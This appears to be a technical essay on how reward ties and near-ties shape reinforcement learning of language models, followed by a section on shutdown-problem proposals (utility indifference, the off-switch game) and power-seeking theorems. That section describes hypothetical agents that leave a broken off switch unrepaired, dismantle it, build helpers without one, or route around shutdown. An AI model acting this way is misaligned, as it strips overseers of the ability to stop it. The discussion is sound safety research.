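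As the previous section explained, a KL penalty should instead preserve the original odds among the correct answers. Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail if the model cannot represent the ideal policy and training must select another. In his example with five possible answers, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original odds. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Weakening the penalty can favor this narrower policy, which the penalized objective ranks higher when the penalty's weight β is below about 0.064.

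Large commercial models also vary little in their answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to each of 128 graph problems. All 1,024 were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same coloring. This result is consistent with tie-breaking under a correctness reward but does not establish it, because such models go through many kinds of training.

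### Which solution wins?

The feedback loop amplifies small initial differences, so the outcome should depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch, so they knew which solution formats the models had seen. One dataset contained short programs, another programs in a different style, and a third solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems.

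A model with 150 million parameters soon wrote almost all its solutions as short programs, while one with a billion parameters, trained on the same mixture, came to prefer prose. The winning format was usually the one in which the model was most accurate, so this is mostly not tie-breaking. Ties also cannot explain the exception, in which the small model had seen more of the second programming style in its original training. It settled on that style even though it was less accurate, and its overall accuracy fell.

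The short programs begin with a description in either single or double quotation marks. The choice doesn't affect the program's result, so it is close to a pure tie. Before reinforcement learning the model used both kinds, and during training it settled on one.

### A tie or a wrong reward?

The remedy for an unwanted behavior depends on whether it tied with the wanted behavior or earned more reward. Let d be the expected reward of the unwanted behavior minus that of the wanted one. If d = 0, any positive bonus for the wanted behavior is enough, and the expected original reward stays the same. If d is positive, the bonus must be larger than d, and the expected original reward falls by d.

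Studies of the language in which models reason have found cases of both kinds. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian translations of school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. As the model switched to English, the share of Ukrainian words in its answers to test problems fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and its accuracy rose by 17 points to 71%. An extra reward for staying in Ukrainian largely prevented the switch but also reduced the gain in accuracy. English was earning the model more reward, so the two languages were not tied.

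Whether two languages nearly tie can depend on how hard the training problems are. When the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on easy problems in Korean, 94% of the words in its answers to easy test problems were still Korean. When they added harder problems to the training data, that share fell to 14.5%.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found no such switch with Greek. Their original model never reasoned in Greek, so they first fine-tuned it on Greek examples. They then trained it with rewards for correct answers, the requested format and finishing within a length limit, but no reward for Greek and no KL penalty. The share of reasoning in Greek was 98.0% before this stage and 98.2% after it, and a control model trained with random rewards ended at 98.1%. Adding a reward for the right language left accuracy unchanged at 77.2%.

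These results are consistent with a near-tie that the earlier fine-tuning had already broken. But the experiment had only one run for each reward. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated an earlier fine-tuning run with different random seeds, average accuracy varied by 7.7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points between the languages.

Evidence on instruction-following is equally hard to classify. Xu cites a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which training Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning raised its share of correct answers from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered the share of responses that met all the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. A model that skipped constraints because they didn't affect its reward would show this pattern. So would a model that reached more correct answers because it ignored the constraints, in which case the reward would have favored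 disobedience.

### How strong is a small added reward?

Xu cites a length-control method by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) as a successful tie-breaker. A correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer loses 0.0003 points for each token it is over or under the length the user requested. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The trained models kept close to the requested lengths and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard length limit.

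The length term breaks ties between correct answers, but it can also outweigh correctness. A correct answer that misses the requested length by 4,000 tokens earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length earns 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the correct one misses by more than about 3,333 tokens.

The language reward in *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is designed so that correctness matters only once the language is right. A response that is not entirely in the user's language receives −1, while a wrong answer in the right language and format receives 0. The resulting models used the right language almost every time. A milder method can be enough if the languages nearly tie. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a language reward and a little multilingual data made Magistral, a reasoning model,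 much more consistent in its language, with very little loss of performance.

A tiny added reward can also have a large effect during training. A common algorithm called GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses

(reward − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

to decide how strongly to reinforce each one. Suppose it samples four correct answers, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 2,000, and the designer subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the formula gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the penalty is only 0.001, the rewards are 0.999, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.998, and the formula gives the same result. The penalty is 100 times smaller, but training pushes just as hard towards short answers.

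If all four answers are wrong, the same calculation reinforces the shorter wrong ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that length penalties in GRPO often make length and accuracy collapse suddenly. So training with a small penalty can go badly even if the penalty ranks all the policies as the designer wants.

### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu also tested directly whether a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behavior. The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which handles images and text. Training used three groups of prompts, covering safety, human values and general topics, each with its own reward model.

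Models 1 and 2 differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model. Model 3 had the same rewards as Model 1, but Xu removed from its training data about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences in scores on safety and human-values tests outside the training data, despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

The results show that a seemingly minor change in the set-up can matter, but not that ties were responsible. Xu does not report how much the reward model changed or how much two runs with the same rewards would have differed. The 200 removed prompts may also have contained most of the information about borderline cases. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

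One such test would score both models with the original reward. If ties explain the difference, Models 1 and 2 should earn nearly the same reward even though they behave differently. Repeated runs with unchanged rewards would also be needed to show how much behavior varies by chance.

### An agent with no reason to repair its off switch

Ties in language models arise because the reward leaves something out, but designers have also proposed creating ties on purpose. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing this reason through *utility indifference*. An agent that shuts down is compensated with the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown.

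In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues listed what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when someone presses the button, and neither prevent nor cause the press. It should also ensure that any new agents it creates behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that Soares and colleagues wanted such an agent to tend to repair the button if it broke.

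Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down also brings it 10 in compensation, and its shutdown button is broken. The agent is exactly indifferent between working and shutting down, so it has no reason to repair the button.

| Agent's choice | Nobody tries to shut it down | Someone tries to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button broken | 10 | 10 |
| Repair it at a cost of 0.01 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
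| Use its parts for a gain of 0.01 | 10.01 | 10.01 |

The two columns are identical, so the chance that someone will want to shut the agent down has no effect on its choice. If repairs use no resources and the parts are useless, all three choices tie. A loss of 0.01 from repairs is enough to rule them out, and a gain of 0.01 from the parts is enough to make the agent dismantle the button. If the repair also fixed a useful machine, a gain of 0.01 from that would be enough to make the agent carry it out. The people in charge may care far more about the button than about any of these amounts, because they would press it if the agent's work turned out to be harmful.

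The same reasoning applies when an agent builds new agents. If a helper is 0.01 cheaper to build without an off switch, an indifferent agent leaves the switch out. *Human Control* (2023) makes the general point that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction, so they may create other agents that will not obey one. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues had already proved that the designs they considered do not meet their requirement about new agents.

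The compensation must also be calculated at the right point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which an agent that is shut down receives what it expected to earn when it reached the state where shutdown was possible. If the agent expects 8 from that state and 10 from a route around it, it takes the other route, because being shut down would bring only 8. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect to earn if it avoided shutdown.

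*Absolutist AI* (2023) considers it nearly impossible to balance the two sides exactly. It proposes an agent that does not need a tie because it prefers to keep running but has duties to obey the button and not to interfere with it. But the agent will have a motive to look for loopholes, so the designer must state the duties precisely and train them in reliably. A duty not to interfere does not require the agent to repair a button that breaks by itself.

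Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to want a working button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies an agent that wants what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −100. Without supervision, the plan has an expected value of −1, so doing nothing is better. If the person can stop the harmful version, the expected value is 9, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 9 in value to repair the button.

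This incentive weakens as the agent becomes more certain. If the chance of harm is only 1 in 10,000, a working button is worth 0.01 to the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach also assumes the agent already pursues the person's goals, which is itself hard to achieve. It offers a method for converting any goal into one that leads the agent to accept shutdown. The basic method meets all the requirements of Soares and colleagues except the one about new agents, and the paper adds an extension to meet that one.

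*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also discusses Thornley's narrower version of the problem, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. An agent can meet both conditions without repairing a broken button. The paper also allows shutdown requests made without a button, and it drops the ban on causing requests because an agent should perhaps encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It does not address the repair of safety measures.

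### Counting reward functions

Some arguments about advanced agents concern what optimal policies do under most objectives. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of reassigning a reward function's values to different states. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for most of the resulting reward functions. By power, they mean the ability to achieve a range of possible goals.

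In a small example, an agent can go left to state A, or go right and choose among states B, C and D. It then stays in that state forever. The four states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Going left is optimal only when A has the highest reward, and swapping the rewards of A and B then makes going right optimal. Each assignment that favors left can therefore be paired with a different one that favors right, so right is optimal in at least half of all assignments.

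Swapping A's reward with C's or D's gives two more partners, and all the partners are different. Right is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, or three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses additional symmetries to prove a bound of three-quarters in an example where Turner and colleagues had proved one-half. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of a certain kind makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

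Ties change what such counts imply about behavior. Suppose that the rewards can only be 0 or 1.

| States with reward 1 | Left is better | Right is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Right is still better more often than left, as the symmetry argument implies. But if three states have a reward of 1, left and right tie in three of the four cases. An agent that breaks ties by going left therefore goes left in most cases, even though left is never strictly better.

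The argument assumes that the environment has the necessary symmetry, that the agent acts optimally and that every reassignment of the rewards counts equally. The last assumption matters most for predictions. The proportion of reward functions that favor an action is the probability of that action only if designers are equally likely to choose each reassignment. If they put the highest reward on state A nine times out of ten, the agent should usually go left, even though three-quarters of the possible assignments favor right.

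Designers choose rewards for particular purposes, and training starts from a model that already has tendencies, so trained policies are not random draws either. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the format that a model used most depended on its size and the mixture of data it had been trained on earlier, even though the reward was the same. Nobody could have predicted this by counting reward functions.

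The objection limits what the theorem can predict about a particular system but doesn't refute it. If going right leads to a million useful states and going left leads to only one, a designer has to single out that one state to make left optimal. Predicting behaviour from the count still requires evidence about which rewards designers choose, which policies training finds and, if several are optimal, how training selects among them.

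### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

Exact ties have probability 0 if a computer draws every reward in a finite discounted process at random from a continuous range. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. Two policies with different weights tie only if the rewards satisfy one exact equation, which has probability 0. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the probability that any two with different weights tie is also 0.

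This does not cover policies with the same weights. Suppose we draw a random reward for each possible final answer. Two solutions that reach the same answer still get the same reward. To break the tie, we would have to draw a separate reward for each solution, so that the reward depended on how the model reached its answer. Utility indifference also creates a tie by design, because it sets the compensation equal to what the agent would otherwise expect.

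Designers also often use only the rewards 0 and 1, which makes ties common. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model by comparing groups of four answers to the same version of a problem. At least one group contained different rewards in only 28 of 600 training steps in one run and 31 of 600 in another. In all the other steps, the reward did not distinguish between the answers in any group, so it gave the algorithm nothing to learn from. Equal rewards in a sample do not prove that whole policies tie, since the four answers may happen to be all right or all wrong.

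Even when exact ties are impossible, near-ties can have the same effect. If an agent has n actions whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best values is 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 actions, this is about 0.001.

A reward model may easily make errors larger than the difference between two actions' true values. Suppose it scores each action with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. If the true values differ by 0.3, it ranks the worse action first about 1.7% of the time. If they differ by 0.01, it does so about 47% of the time, so the choice is almost random even though the actions aren't tied under either the true or the measured reward.

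In experiments, near-ties are also hard to distinguish from real differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, given the random variation between their fine-tuning runs, a reliable test for a 3.2-point difference in accuracy would need about 40 runs of each version.
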